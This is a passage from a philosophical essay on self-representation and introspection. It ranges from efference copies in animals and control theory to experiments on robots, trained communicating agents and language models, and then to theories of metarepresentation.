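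The larger claim is that self-experience is present wherever there is a perspective of this kind. The experiments on flies, crickets and fish provide evidence about the loops but not about experience, so a critic can accept every result and still reject the claim. Christoff and colleagues do make a testable prediction that a process that carries only incoming signals, with no matching command and feedback, will not specify the organism as an agent.

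Jékely and colleagues argue that reafference is almost unavoidable in anything that both moves and senses, and that animals used it long before they evolved efference copies. A jellyfish, for example, can use its gravity sensors to right itself whether its own stroke or a wave tilted it. They use the term "body-self" for the organisation that ties an animal's movement, senses and shape into one unit. In their account, a body-self comes in degrees and needs no brain, and efference copies add "an active neuronal marking" of the difference between self and other.

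The cricket shows why the word "marking" needs care, since it suggests representation. The cricket's inhibiting neuron in effect distinguishes singing from not singing, but the hearing neurons merely respond less. Jékely and colleagues base the body-self on how the whole animal is organised, so their argument does not depend on whether any one signal represents it. That organisation also gives the animal a boundary that does not depend on an observer, which the thermostat lacked.

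*The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness* (2021) draws the much stronger conclusion that only the more advanced form of reafference, with a dedicated neural signal, can be associated with felt sensation. The smallest circuit that qualifies, according to the paper, has a sensory neuron, a motor neuron and a neuron between them that carries the efference copy. Herzog and colleagues' small network argument applies directly, since a three-neuron circuit that met this criterion would be easy to build.

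### Control without a copy

Some theorists of movement doubt that the brain needs a copy of its commands. According to the equilibrium-point hypothesis and the related idea of referent control, the brain sets a position at which the limb would be in balance, and reflexes and the springiness of the muscles bring the limb there without the brain computing the force for each muscle. On this view, moving an arm is like changing the setting on a thermostat. The reflexes that resist an outside push do not resist a voluntary movement, because the position they maintain has changed. This deals with the difficulty that von Holst and Mittelstaedt raised, without subtracting anything from the sensory signal. A change of set point would have dealt with it in the same way for the fly.

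Active inference, discussed earlier in the analysis of Watt's governor, takes a similar view. Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference*, compared it with the standard engineering design, in which a filter uses a copy of the command to estimate the state and a separate part calculates the next command from that estimate. Each design had to bring a simulated 1 kg block to rest at a target on a frictionless surface. The standard design did this from five random starting points. When an outside force that was not in its model began to push the block, its estimate of the block's movement became wrong and the block drifted from the target. Like the cold store's proportional controller, the standard design had no stored value that could build up to match the force. Its filter added further errors because it treated all acceleration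 as the result of the commands.

The active inference design has no copy of its commands. Its model of the block includes an imaginary spring that pulls the block to the target and an imaginary damper that slows it. The controller predicts the sensations that the spring and damper would produce and acts to make them come true. Baltieri and Buckley found that this design compensated for the unknown force, and showed that in linear models the mechanism is equivalent to integral control. This is not quite a fair test of efference copies, since an engineer could add an integrator to the standard design and keep the copy. Still, it shows that a controller can act accurately without a copy of its commands.

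These theories of how animals control their limbs weaken the inference from skilled movement to an efference copy, an inference many people make about humans. They do not undermine the evidence from crickets or fish. The cricket's neuron carries a signal from the motor network to the hearing pathway, whichever theory of arm movements turns out to be best.

*Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) compared simulated agents that know their past actions with agents that do not, in two navigation tasks. The agents without that knowledge had to infer their probable past actions from their observations before they could plan, but they still performed about as well as the others. An efference copy gives an agent a record of its last command, which is accurate unless its memory fails. Removing the copy gives the agent more need to represent what it has done, because it must estimate its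 own behaviour from the evidence and can get it wrong.

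## Experiments on robots, trained agents and language models

Artificial systems allow experiments that animals do not. A researcher can read every number in a program's memory, change one and run the same trial again. The researcher also knows whether anyone gave the program a copy of its own commands. Comparisons between such systems and creatures that recognise themselves go back to some of the earliest autonomous robots.

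### A robot at a mirror and a robot that modelled its body

In the late 1940s the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter built small three-wheeled robots that he called tortoises. Each had a light sensor, a touch sensor and a circuit that he compared to two nerve cells. A lamp on the front was lit while the steering motor ran, and the motor stopped when the light sensor detected a moderately bright light. When a tortoise faced a mirror, it detected its own lamp, which stopped the steering and turned the lamp off. With the light gone, the steering restarted and the lamp came back on, so the robot flickered and jigged in front of the mirror. Walter wrote in *An Imitation of Life* (1950) that similar behaviour in an animal might be taken as evidence of some self-awareness.

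He also reported that two tortoises facing each other moved in a different pattern, so an observer could tell the two situations apart, though no part of the robot could. An assistant with a torch who copied the lamp's flashes exactly would have set off the same dance as the mirror. The dance comes from a feedback loop that runs through the mirror, much as a thermostat's loop runs through the room.

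*Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (2006), by Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson, describes a four-legged robot whose program started with a list of the robot's parts but no information about how they fitted together. The program worked out the arrangement in a repeated cycle.

1. The robot made a movement, and sensors recorded how its body tilted.
2. The program searched for body plans that would have tilted in the same way in a simulation.
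3. Several different plans usually fitted, so the program looked for a movement on which they disagreed, and the robot made that movement next.

After several rounds, the program used the best plan to find a way of walking, and the robot then walked that way. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the same process produced a new plan and a gait that compensated for the damage.

The stored body plan stood for the robot's whole body, and it was wrong from the time of the damage until the program revised it. The program also tried out movements on the plan instead of on the body, which is what Ramsey required of a genuine representation. This is a much richer case than the wheeled robot that corrected its stored wheel radius. But if someone had connected the program to the motors and sensors of a second robot, it would have modelled that robot in the same way. The program modelled whatever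 body it was connected to, and it did not need to treat that body as its own.

### Two agents and an echo

Bongard and his colleagues designed their program to build a model of the robot. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Zengqing Wu and Chuan Xiao asked whether training could produce a form of self-monitoring that nobody had designed. They trained pairs of small neural networks to play a cooperative game that lasts ten steps. At the start of a game, each agent receives a number from 0 to 2, which the paper calls its private state, and a second number, its context. The private state appears only at the first step, so the agent has to store it. At every step, each agent must give one answer that depends on its own number and one that depends on its partner's. The correct answer about the partner is

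(partner's number + own context + step) mod 3

where "mod 3" means the remainder after division by 3. With a context of 4, at step 3, with a partner whose number is 1, the sum is 8 and the correct answer is 2. An agent that does not know its partner's number can only guess, and guesses correctly a third of the time.

Each agent can send its partner one token per step, either one of six symbols with no fixed meaning or a seventh that stands for silence. Sending a symbol slightly reduces the reward. Each pair developed its own code, and messages raised the agents' accuracy about their partner's number from 33 to 91 per cent. Agents from different pairs gained almost nothing from each other's messages, and sometimes did worse than with silence, because the same symbol meant different things to them.

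The private state belongs to the agent much as a dealt card belongs to a player. Unlike hunger or a flat battery, it isn't a condition of the network itself. An agent that stores its number and sends it to its partner is therefore weak evidence of self-representation. The messages are a better case because the agent produces them.

To study how agents deal with their own messages, Wu and Xiao added an echo. At each step the agent also receives the token it sent at the previous step, but a quarter of the time the channel replaces that token with a random one. The partner receives the same damaged token, so an agent can tell from the echo what its partner received. Across ten separate training runs, a corrupted echo raised the sender's probability of speaking at the next step by an average of 11.8 percentage points. The same corruption changed the receiver's probability of speaking by 0.1 percentage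 points.

The effect varied widely between runs. It was positive in all of them, but the smallest was 0.014. In three runs the agents often sent a message after a corrupted echo, in five they did so just under a tenth of the time, and in two they hardly ever did. Agents trained without an echo did not respond this way (−0.002), yet messages helped them almost as much as they helped the others. Detecting a damaged message was therefore useful but not necessary in this game.

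### Testing whose message the echo carries

An agent might respond to any odd token on an extra input line. To test this, Wu and Xiao trained ten more pairs whose echo line carried a token that the same agent had sent at the same step of a different game. Each token appeared as often as before but was unrelated to the current message. To compare these agents with those that had a true echo, they forced a mismatch and read the exact probability of speaking from the network. This method gives larger figures than the one that produced 0.118, so the two sets are not directly comparable. A mismatch raised the probability of speaking by 0.23 in agents with a true echo and by about 0.000002 in agents with the unrelated one.

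This result rules out a fixed reaction to odd tokens, but one would expect it of any system that learns from reward. The unrelated line carries no useful information, so training gives an agent no reason to use it. Agents with a true echo also responded in proportion to the benefit. Their probability of speaking rose by 0.36 when the mismatch came at step 1, by 0.16 at step 2 and by 0.03 at step 3. The value of the next message to the partner fell in a similar way, since by step 3 the partner usually knew the number already.

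The version with no labelled "self" slot is more informative. Each agent receives both agents' tokens in random order, with nothing to show which is which. The agents still learned to tell the two tokens apart. Changing an agent's own token raised its probability of speaking by 0.235, averaged over five runs, while changing its partner's token raised it by 0.070.

An agent could do this by looking for the token it has just sent. Suppose it sent 4 and its partner sent 2. If it receives 2 and 4, the 4 is its own and the 2 is its partner's. If it receives 2 and 5, its own message may have been lost. But if the partner also sent 4, and the channel changed the agent's 4 into a 5, the agent will take its partner's 4 for its own and its own altered token for its partner's. The paper does not establish that agents use this method, and they may rely partly on how often each partner uses each token,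 but either method can lead to this error. Unlike the circuits that compare an animal's commands with their effects, these agents receive their partner's signals mixed with their own, so they can mistake one for the other.

### What the hidden states contain

Wu and Xiao also argue that an agent compares the echo with the message it "meant" to send. Part of their evidence comes from probes, simple programs used to read a quantity from a network's hidden state (the list of 128 numbers it carries from step to step). A probe always recovered the token the agent had chosen, but recovered the token the channel transmitted only 74.7 per cent of the time.

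This gap may show very little. The network computes its hidden state before the channel corrupts the message, so the state cannot contain information about the corruption. The best a probe can do is guess that the message got through, which is right about three quarters of the time. The perfect score for the chosen token is also expected, because the network chooses each token by a simple calculation on the same hidden state. On this description, which the main text supports, timing alone produces the gap. An appendix instead describes the probe as predicting the previous step's token after its echo has arrived. If that is right, the network stores the token it chose more accurately than the one that came back, but a good record of the chosen token does not show that the network compares anything with it.

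The paper's argument that agents compare the echo with their intention, and not with what they transmitted, has a similar weakness. The agents responded with the same increase, 0.141, whether the experimenters changed the message on its way to the partner or delivered it correctly and changed only the echo. But a sender's only information about the transmission is the echo, so its inputs at the next step are identical in the two cases and it could not have responded differently.

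The best evidence of a comparison comes one step later, after the echo arrives. A probe can then tell whether the message was corrupted about 93 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for always answering "no". It also works fairly well on kinds of corruption that did not occur in training. So the hidden state varies with whether the agent's last message went wrong. Wu and Xiao tried to find out whether the network stores this fact separately from the tokens themselves. They found the two heavily entangled and did not claim they are separate.

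How far the response is a correction is less clear. In a variant of the game in which an agent's number could change once, at step 2 or 3, a sender that had received a wrong echo nearly always sent the token for its new number. But in the original game, 39 per cent of the tokens agents sent after a mismatch matched the faulty echo, compared with 2 per cent when the experimenters silenced the echo. The paper takes this to mean that the echo supplies the content of the reply, which is odd for a correction because the echo contains the error.

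### Thermometers, thermostats and learned references

Wu and Xiao explain monitoring by contrast with a thermometer, which responds to the temperature but cannot detect that its reading is wrong and change its behaviour. Their agents do something like detecting and correcting errors in their own messages. To the objection that a thermostat also compares and corrects, they reply that its reference comes from outside, because people choose the set point and designed the rule that turns circumstances into a set point. The agents' reference is the token that their own network chose, by a rule that they learned. The reward depended on whether the pair answered correctly and did not specify which token should mean what.

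To test this answer, consider a heating controller that learns its set point. Nobody gives it a target temperature. Each day it holds the house at some temperature s and receives a penalty for the fuel it burned and the complaints it caused:

penalty = s + (w/2)(22 − s)²

Here w expresses how much the household minds the cold. The controller tries slightly higher and lower set points on different days and keeps whichever gives the lower penalty. The penalty is lowest at s = 22 − 1/w, so the controller settles at 20 °C where w is 0.5 and at 21 °C where w is 1. Given enough time, it could learn a separate set point for each hour of the day and each outdoor temperature. Its reference would then be learned in both of the senses that matter to Wu and Xiao, but a learned reference is not enough for self-monitoring, because the controller would still be comparing the temperature of a room with a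 number.

A heating system can easily be made arbitrary, which answers the possible objection that the agents' codes are arbitrary whereas the household's preferences fix the controller's set point. Suppose two heaters share a fuse that blows if both run at once, and each learns when to run from a penalty for blown fuses. The left heater might end up running in the first half of each hour in one house, and the right heater in another. Each heater then checks the clock against a schedule that nobody specified and that could just as well have been the reverse.

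The reference does not seem to need to be learned either. If an engineer typed the trained agent's numbers into a new network by hand, the copy would respond to a corrupted echo in exactly the same way without having learned its reference. Someone who thinks that only the original monitors itself must hold that a system's history matters in addition to its present workings. Dretske held something like this, since he thought that learning can give a state a function that does not derive from a designer. The distinction between learned and designed references then bears on where a state's function comes from, not on what the state is about.

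The agents differ from a thermostat mainly in checking their own output, but designed devices do this too. In most modern cars, many small controllers share a pair of wires. While a controller sends a message, such as a reading of the engine's temperature, it reads the wires back bit by bit. If a bit in the body of the message differs from the one it sent, the controller stops, signals an error and sends the message again. The wires have no section reserved for the sender's own signal, so the controller is in roughly the position of an agent without a labelled slot. Like the parity check in the Apollo computer, this check tests something the device itself produced. If the agents represent a state of their own when they detect a damaged message, there is a strong case that the controller does too, although on Dretske's view its designers gave it that function.

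The experiment does establish that a comparison of this kind can arise without anyone designing it. The experimenters supplied the echo and the reward, and the comparison developed through training.

### Can a language model report its own settings?

Unlike the agents, which had no words for their own states, large language models produce fluent descriptions of their own workings, whether or not those descriptions are true. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, give the example of Google's Gemini, which wrote a poem about elephants and then described how it had written it. It claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. It was most likely imitating what human writers say.

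Under Comșa and Shanahan's minimal definition, a model's report about itself is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. The description of the poem does not qualify because the model's workings probably had little to do with what it wrote.

Comșa and Shanahan's positive example concerns sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. A language model gives each possible next word a score z, and the program picks a word with a probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose two words have scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the program picks the higher-scoring word 88 per cent of the time, and at 1.5 only 66 per cent of the time. Comșa and Shanahan set the temperature low and asked Gemini to estimate it. The model wrote that its recent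 responses had been consistent and not very creative, and concluded that its temperature was relatively low. Given the same prompt at a high temperature, it did not report its temperature accurately. When such a report is right, the temperature has affected the text and the text has affected the report, which is all the definition requires.

The definition covers only language models, but its conditions are very easy to meet. A thermostat's low-battery warning accurately describes an internal state, and the battery's voltage causes the warning. Comșa and Shanahan intended the definition to be lightweight, and presumed that no conscious experience accompanies the introspection it describes.

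Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, argue that a report can be accurate and caused by the internal state it describes without being introspective. They imagine someone who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows the sleeper the thermometer when they wake. The sleeper reads it and correctly concludes that they have a fever. Their temperature caused the report, but they have not introspected, because anyone else in the room could have read the same thermometer. On the paper's definition, introspection must give a system information about its internal states more reliably than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less.

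They tested four models from OpenAI and Google in June 2025. They asked each model to write a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), and then to say whether its temperature was high or low. The models almost always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. In a second experiment, each model judged the temperature behind its own sentences and those of the other models. No model did better on its own sentences, and accuracy was no better than chance.

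These results count against the temperature example even on the minimal definition, since reports at chance level are accurate only by luck. They are weaker evidence about introspection in general, because temperature acts on the scores after the network has computed them. Nothing inside the network varies with temperature until a chosen word is fed back as input, so a model could fail to report its temperature and still report states that its network does contain.

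Whether simple devices meet the stricter definition depends on what the third party is allowed to do. The circuit that checks a thermostat's battery compares one voltage with one threshold. It has privileged access compared with someone who can only watch the heating go on and off, who would find it much harder to tell that the battery was weak. But someone who could open the case and attach a voltmeter would do just as well as the circuit. Song and colleagues recognise a version of this difficulty, and suggest that the definition could leave out states that are too "low level", such as the value of a single neuron. That would exclude the battery, but someone would then have to say which states are high-level enough, and why.

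### Reports on an injected state

A better test would change something inside the network and check whether the model's report changed too. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with several versions of Anthropic's model Claude. He recorded the model's activations (the numbers its network computes) while it processed text in capital letters, and subtracted its activations for a control text to get a rough vector for "all caps". He added this vector to the activations while the model was answering an unrelated question about whether it noticed an injected thought. In one trial the model reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best models he tested, detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time when he injected it at the place and strength that worked best.

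Lindsey counts a model's description of its internal state as introspective only if it meets four criteria.

1. The description is accurate.
2. It is grounded, which means that it would have been different if the state had been different.
3. The influence of the state on the description is internal, and does not pass through text that the model has already written.
4. The description comes from an internal representation of the state itself, and is not a direct translation of the state into words.

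Gemini's estimate of its temperature fails the third criterion, because Gemini had to read its own output to make it. The low-battery warning meets the first three, so only the fourth can exclude it. Lindsey explains the fourth with a model whose neurons are stimulated so that it tends to say "love". Asked what it is thinking about, the model begins "I am thinking about", as anyone might, and the stimulation then supplies "love". The report is accurate, grounded and internal, but the model never registered anything about its own state before the word came out. To meet the fourth criterion, it would have had to represent internally that it was thinking about love, not just have the thought.

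He admits that his experiments do not show such a representation directly. Instead he asked questions whose answers the injected state could not produce by itself. An injected "love" might push a model to write "love", but not to write "yes" when someone asks whether it notices anything unusual. To answer "yes", the model has to do something further with the injected state.

A simple device can also do more than display one of its states. The program that checked the cart's Kalman filter for mismatches in one direction could light a lamp marked "something unusual", and the lamp would depend on a calculation about the filter's states. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) raise the related objection that the language models' behaviour is consistent with a general anomaly detector. Showing that a model represents the anomaly as a fact about its own thinking would take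 more evidence.

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the corrupted echo. He wrote the start of the model's reply himself, included the out-of-place word "bread", and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. Claude Opus 4.1 answered that the word was an accident. But when he injected a vector for "bread" into its activations before that point, it accepted the word as intentional. The model's answer therefore depended on its activations before the word appeared, as well as on the text. It could also be wrong about itself, since it claimed to have intended a word that Lindsey had written.

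### Reporting whether and reporting where

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues looked for the parts of a network that produce such reports. They gave three smaller models, Qwen3-4B, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, a list of ten labelled words. On some trials they injected a concept vector at one of the words, and on others they changed nothing. The model had to answer with the label of the affected word or with "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so that the model could not draw on anything it had already written. Averaged over several kinds of label, the models named the right position 54, 44 and 66 per cent of the time, respectively, compared with 10 per cent for guessing among the positions.

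The researchers then copied the outputs of individual attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text, from one run of a model into another. A set of 32 "gate heads", 3 to 4 per cent of the total, influenced whether the model reported any position. One or two "router heads" in a later layer helped select the position. When the gate heads' outputs came from a run with an injection at one word and the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another, the model named the router heads' word in 38 to 40 per cent of trials and the gate heads' word in 3 to 5 per cent. When the researchers restored the gate heads to their normal values, the model tended to answer "none" even if the router heads still carried a location.

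Zou and colleagues consider this indirect evidence for Lindsey's fourth criterion, because information about the injection did not pass straight into the answer. It is good evidence against a direct translation of the injection into the answer. But a fire alarm panel can have the same organisation. Lamps on the panel show which zone has triggered a detector, and a separate relay determines whether the panel reports anything. With the relay off, no zone appears, although the detectors still send signals. The panel has a step between signal and report, but that step need not represent the signals as signals.

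A further control was meant to show that the models were not just detecting anomalies. Injections in 600 random directions, as strong as the concept vectors, produced no more position reports than trials without any injection, so a disturbance of that strength was not enough by itself. However, the researchers had first searched each model's English vocabulary and kept the 300 concepts that it located most accurately, and they did not screen the random directions in this way. Some random directions might also have worked if the researchers had searched through thousands of them. The result does show that the models respond to particular kinds of change, which simple devices such as smoke detectors also do.

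### Neurons that adjust confidence

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu, Gurnee and colleagues, 2024) describes neurons that have almost the same effect as sampling temperature. Just before a model computes its scores, a normalising step divides its internal vector by the vector's size. These neurons add to the vector in directions that hardly affect the scores directly. This makes the vector larger, so the normalising step shrinks the rest of the vector and the scores move closer together.

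In a simplified example, suppose the part of the vector that determines the scores has length 4 and the part that the scores ignore has length 3. The whole vector has length 5, so normalisation reduces the scoring part to 0.8. If a neuron raises the ignored part to 7.5, the whole vector's length becomes 8.5 and the scoring part falls to 0.47 after normalisation. All the differences between scores shrink by a factor of 1.7, as they would if the temperature rose from 1 to 1.7. For two words whose scores differed by 1, the probability of the higher-scoring one falls from 73 to 64 per cent. The words keep the same ranking, but the model becomes less confident.

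Such a neuron clearly regulates confidence, because changing its activity changes how confident the output is. It is less clear that the neuron represents confidence. Its activity helps to set the confidence, so it can hardly be wrong about it, just as the gain that a self-tuning controller stores cannot be wrong about the controller's gain. But the neuron could be wrong about how likely the model is to be right. If it lowers the model's confidence to 64 per cent in cases where the model is right 90 per cent of the time, one could describe it as underestimating the model's reliability.

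That description would fit only if the neuron tracked the model's reliability and not just some feature of the text. In one of the paper's case studies, on passages that repeat earlier text, these neurons hedge against too much confidence that the repetition will continue. A neuron that responded only to repetition would be like the variance in a standard Kalman filter, which concerns the filter's own accuracy but depends on figures fixed in advance. An experimenter could test this by damaging an earlier part of the network so that the model made more mistakes on the same text. If the neuron's activity rose to match, it would be tracking the model's reliability, and if it stayed the same, it would be responding to the text.

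A second test would check whether anything else in the model uses the neuron's activity as information. An experimenter could raise the activity while the model answered a question, return it to normal, and then ask how sure the model had been. If the activity were still raised during the report, the report itself would become more random. The experimenter would also have to keep the text of the answer the same with and without the raised activity, so that the model could not judge its confidence by rereading it. If the reported confidence still fell, the model would have access to an earlier state of its own, and the neuron's activity would do more than adjust the scores.

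## Conditions that might separate representing from regulating

To find out whether a neuron represents a language model's reliability or only adjusts its confidence, an experimenter needs a standard for representation that requires more than sensing and correcting. Some philosophers require that a state keep performing its function when the feedback loop is open, or that the system detect its own errors. Others require that the thing represented be itself a representation, that the system represent itself as itself, or that the state's accuracy explain what the system achieves. Whether a thermostat, a governor or a more complex controller qualifies depends on the standard. To give the simple devices the best chance of qualifying, the comparisons below count the plant (the thing being controlled) as part of the system, so the temperature of a room is a state of the system that heats it.

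### Working with the feedback loop open

The philosopher John Haugeland argued that a system needs a representation when it has to deal with something that is not always there to guide it. Something inside the system must then stand in for the absent thing. A plant whose leaves follow the sun does not need a representation, because the sunlight itself guides the leaves. By this standard, a thermostat's coil and a governor's arms represent nothing, because the coil responds to the room, and the arms to the engine, only while in contact with it.

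It is less obvious why a system would need a stand-in for itself, because the system is always present. Grush (2004) gives a reason in *The emulation theory of representation*. Signals from the limbs reach the brain late, so he proposes that the brain contains an "emulator", a forward model of the body that supplies the expected feedback sooner. The emulator might be a large table of past commands and their results, or it might have working parts that correspond to quantities such as the angle of the elbow and interact as those quantities do.

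An emulator can also run without the body. The brain must then stop the senses from correcting the emulator and keep motor commands from reaching the muscles. Grush thinks people imagine movements this way, and he compares it to flying in a flight simulator. A pilot who moved her hands and feet in an empty room would get no instrument readings. Likewise, motor commands would produce no imagined sensations unless they drove an emulator.

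Grush applies the idea to phantom limbs. Some people who have lost an arm can move the phantom at will, while others cannot, and many of those who cannot had a paralysed arm for some time before the amputation. Grush took this pattern from the neuroscientist Vilayanur Ramachandran and noted that it has exceptions. He suggests that during the paralysis every command led to the same unchanging feedback, so the emulator learned that commands have no effect. After a sudden amputation, nothing contradicts what the emulator had already learned, that commands move the arm. If the explanation is right, both groups have a model of their own body that keeps working without the arm and wrongly includes it.

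The cart's Kalman filter already does part of this, since its estimate keeps moving with the commands after the position sensor fails. The variance then grows by 1 m² at each step, so after ten steps it has risen from 1 to 11 m², a typical error of about 3.3 m. The filter still has a usable estimate of the cart's position when no signal from the cart reaches it, so it passes the test that Haugeland's reasoning suggests. Grush could accept this result, since he and the philosopher Andy Clark had argued earlier that circuits of this kind are a minimal but real case of internal representation.

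A stricter condition could require a system to predict the results of commands that it is not carrying out. A filter that coasts through a sensor failure only follows commands that the motor is carrying out. Suppose a cart is at about 12.5 m and a wall stands at 21 m. A planning program could disconnect the motor, feed five moves of 2 m through the filter's prediction step, get a position of 22.5 m, and reject the plan because the cart would hit the wall. The arithmetic is the same as in coasting, but an ordinary filter does not use it this way, so the stricter condition would exclude it. The condition would admit many factory controllers, which use model predictive control to test commands this way before issuing them.

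The condition also comes in degrees, because the filter can give more or less weight to each mismatch. With a weight of 1, the estimate would copy the sensor, and the filter would add nothing to ordinary feedback. With a weight of 0, the estimate would depend on the commands alone, as in Grush's account of imagery.

The best objection to requiring that representations work without contact with what they represent is that some never do. A fuel gauge is useless once its float is disconnected, but until then it can be right or wrong about how full the tank is. Heat-sensitive neurons in a mammal's hypothalamus are similar. A timer that switches on a porch light at six does stand in for dusk without detecting it, but few people would say it is much closer to representing something than a thermostat is. Working without contact matters for planning, but it seems neither necessary nor sufficient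 for having a state that can be right or wrong.

### Registering one's own mistakes

The philosopher Mark Bickhard objects that, on most theories of representation, only an outside observer can tell that a representation is wrong. Animals learn from some of their mistakes, so they must be able to detect some of them, and such theories don't account for this. The requirement that a representation's user can detect its errors also appears in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* (Pain and Mann 2024). The paper reports the philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski's view that ordinary maps are the best model of representation, partly because people can use a map away from the place it shows and can find out that it is wrong. A walker who finds no bridge where the map shows one has found an error in the map.

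Being off the set point does not count as registering a mistake, because a control error is the gap between the reading and the set point, while an estimation error is the gap between the reading and the true temperature. The thermostat whose sensor reads 2 °C too high fails the condition because no part of it responds to the 2 °C. The cold store's integral controller also fails, because it drives its faulty reading to exactly zero without correcting the fault. The heating controller that detects the house using a tenth less heat than expected does much better, because its alarm responds to a sign that its own reading is false.

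The echo-trained agents do not pass. An agent detects that its message went wrong on the way, but its own record of what it sent is correct, so it has not detected a mistake about itself. An agent without labelled slots can make such a mistake, by taking its partner's token for its own, but nothing in it detects the error.

If a state represents something only when another state can register its errors, a regress threatens, because the heating controller's alarm would need an alarm of its own. The alarm can be false, for instance when the owner has improved the insulation, and nothing in the controller registers that. The philosophers Krystyna Bielecka and Marcin Miłkowski answer that a system can detect error by checking its representations against one another. If the thermometer indicates 20 °C and the heat consumption indicates 18 °C, either can reveal a mistake in the other, so neither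 needs a separate monitor. However, consistent representations can still be false, as when two thermometers both read 2 °C too high.

The condition may also be too strict about people. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has just measured them. The person knows about the mistake, but the visual system doesn't detect it. A defender can say that only the whole person, not each of the person's states, has to be able to find errors. But then whether something meets the condition depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If the owner is part of the heating system, an ordinary thermostat passes, because the owner can check it against a second thermometer.

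### Representing a representation

A reading is a representation, so a fault alarm about a reading's accuracy is about a representation. Philosophers call such a state a metarepresentation, and many regard having one as a sophisticated achievement. Shea (2012), in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, argued that a common brain signal, the reward prediction error, is one. On his fairly strict test, a state must concern another representation, and whether the state is correct must depend on what that other representation stands for.

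A blog post about the paper of the same title, *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014), uses a price tag to explain the test. The remark that the tag came out of a dot-matrix printer is about the vehicle, while the remark that the price is lower than last week is about the content. Only the second remark is a metarepresentation.

Shea's signal comes from neurons in the midbrain that release dopamine. The neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded from them in monkeys that had learned that a light or sound came about a second before a squirt of juice. The neurons fired more after the cue and showed no response to the juice that followed. If juice came without the cue, they fired more. If the cue came and the juice did not, their firing dropped at the moment when the juice was due. The signal therefore follows the difference between the reward received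 and the reward expected, and learning can use it as follows:

new value = old value + α(reward − old value)

Suppose the brain's stored estimate of the reward for an action is 4, the action brings a reward of 7, and the learning rate is 0.1. The error signal is 3 and the estimate rises to 4.3. According to Shea, the signal has two contents. One is that the estimate differs from the present feedback by 3, and the other is an instruction to raise the estimate in proportion to that difference.

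A critic could propose a simpler content that concerns only the world, namely that the reward was 3 better than usual. The two proposals give different results if the stored value is wrong. Suppose the action has always produced a reward of 7, but brain damage has lowered the stored value to 4. Another reward of 7 is no better than usual, so the simpler content is false, but the signal still correctly raises an estimate that is too low. Shea's proposal explains why learning works in this case and the simpler one does not, which is a good reason to prefer his.

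Shea does not extend the claim to every circuit that compares two quantities. The thermostat compares a reading with a set point, and the result changes the room, not the reading or the set point. The cold store's integral controller is harder to exclude. Its error x is a temperature, but within about one unit of time x comes to be almost exactly a quarter of the gap between the heat leak d and the stored value z. The store therefore changes according to

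z′ = 4x ≈ d − z

which has the same form as the rule for learning rewards. One could say that x means "the stored value is too low". Against this, no part of the controller compares z with anything. The link between x and z runs through the room, and if someone held the room at a fixed temperature by other means, x would no longer vary with z at all. The brain, on Shea's account, calculates its signal from the stored value itself.

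Pain and Mann extend the argument to predictive processing, the theory that the brain is a hierarchy of models in which each predicts the activity of the one below and receives the mismatch in return. They consider it unsettled whether brains contain such hierarchies. If brains do, the mismatch signals indicate whether a prediction was inaccurate and by how much, so these signals are also metarepresentations. On their account, content derives from functions that arise through selection, which includes explicit design. The mismatch in the cart's filter should therefore also count as a metarepresentation.

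Whether the signal is true can depend on how its content is worded. When the cart's filter correctly predicted 12 m but the sensor read 13 m, the signal is true if it means that the prediction differs from the feedback by 1 m, as in Shea's wording, but false if it means that the prediction was wrong by 1 m, as in Pain and Mann's. A bad sensor can therefore make the signal false on Pain and Mann's wording, while on Shea's only a subtraction error by the filter could.

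Checks on messages fail this condition most clearly. The parity check in the Apollo computer counts the ones in a word, whatever the word stands for, so it fails as the dot-matrix printer does. The echo-trained agents are a doubtful case, because they could compare the token they sent with the token that came back without using the meaning of either.

### Regulating a mind without representing it

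If Shea is right, even animals with no idea of a mind metarepresent. The philosopher Joëlle Proust thinks that creatures can monitor their own cognition without metarepresenting. Proust (2019) treats metacognition as the control of one's own cognitive activity. She points out that the word's Greek prefix leads people to think instead of a representation about a representation. On that reading, a creature would need concepts of mental states and of knowledge, and would have to judge whether its beliefs were justified.

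Someone trying to remember a name may feel that it is about to come and so keep trying. If the feeling fades, the person gives up. On Proust's view, the feeling evaluates the search and guides it, but the person need not represent the search as a mental process. If so, a creature could regulate its own mental states without representing them as mental states. A program that stopped searching a database when new partial matches became rare would do something similar, though presumably without a feeling.

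Peter Carruthers draws a sharper line between representing and regulating. In some experiments, monkeys judge whether a pattern on a screen is dense or sparse, and they can skip a trial. They skip mostly when the pattern is near the boundary, and many psychologists conclude that they monitor their own uncertainty. Carruthers explains the result through the strength of first-order states. Near the boundary, the inclinations to answer "dense" and "sparse" are both weak and nearly equal, so the monkey takes the safe option of skipping. Similarly, a heating and cooling unit can stay off between 19 and 21 °C without representing itself as unsure.

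Carruthers would drop the word "metacognition" in this debate and speak of executive processes, which manage other mental processes, and metarepresentational ones, which represent them. His dispute with Proust is partly about that word, since both hold that management can occur without metarepresentation. He has also criticised Shea's suggestions, disagreeing with him about what an error signal represents. Carruthers thinks the more plausible cases of representing one's own mind without concepts are the brain's appraisals of whether mental effort is worth making.

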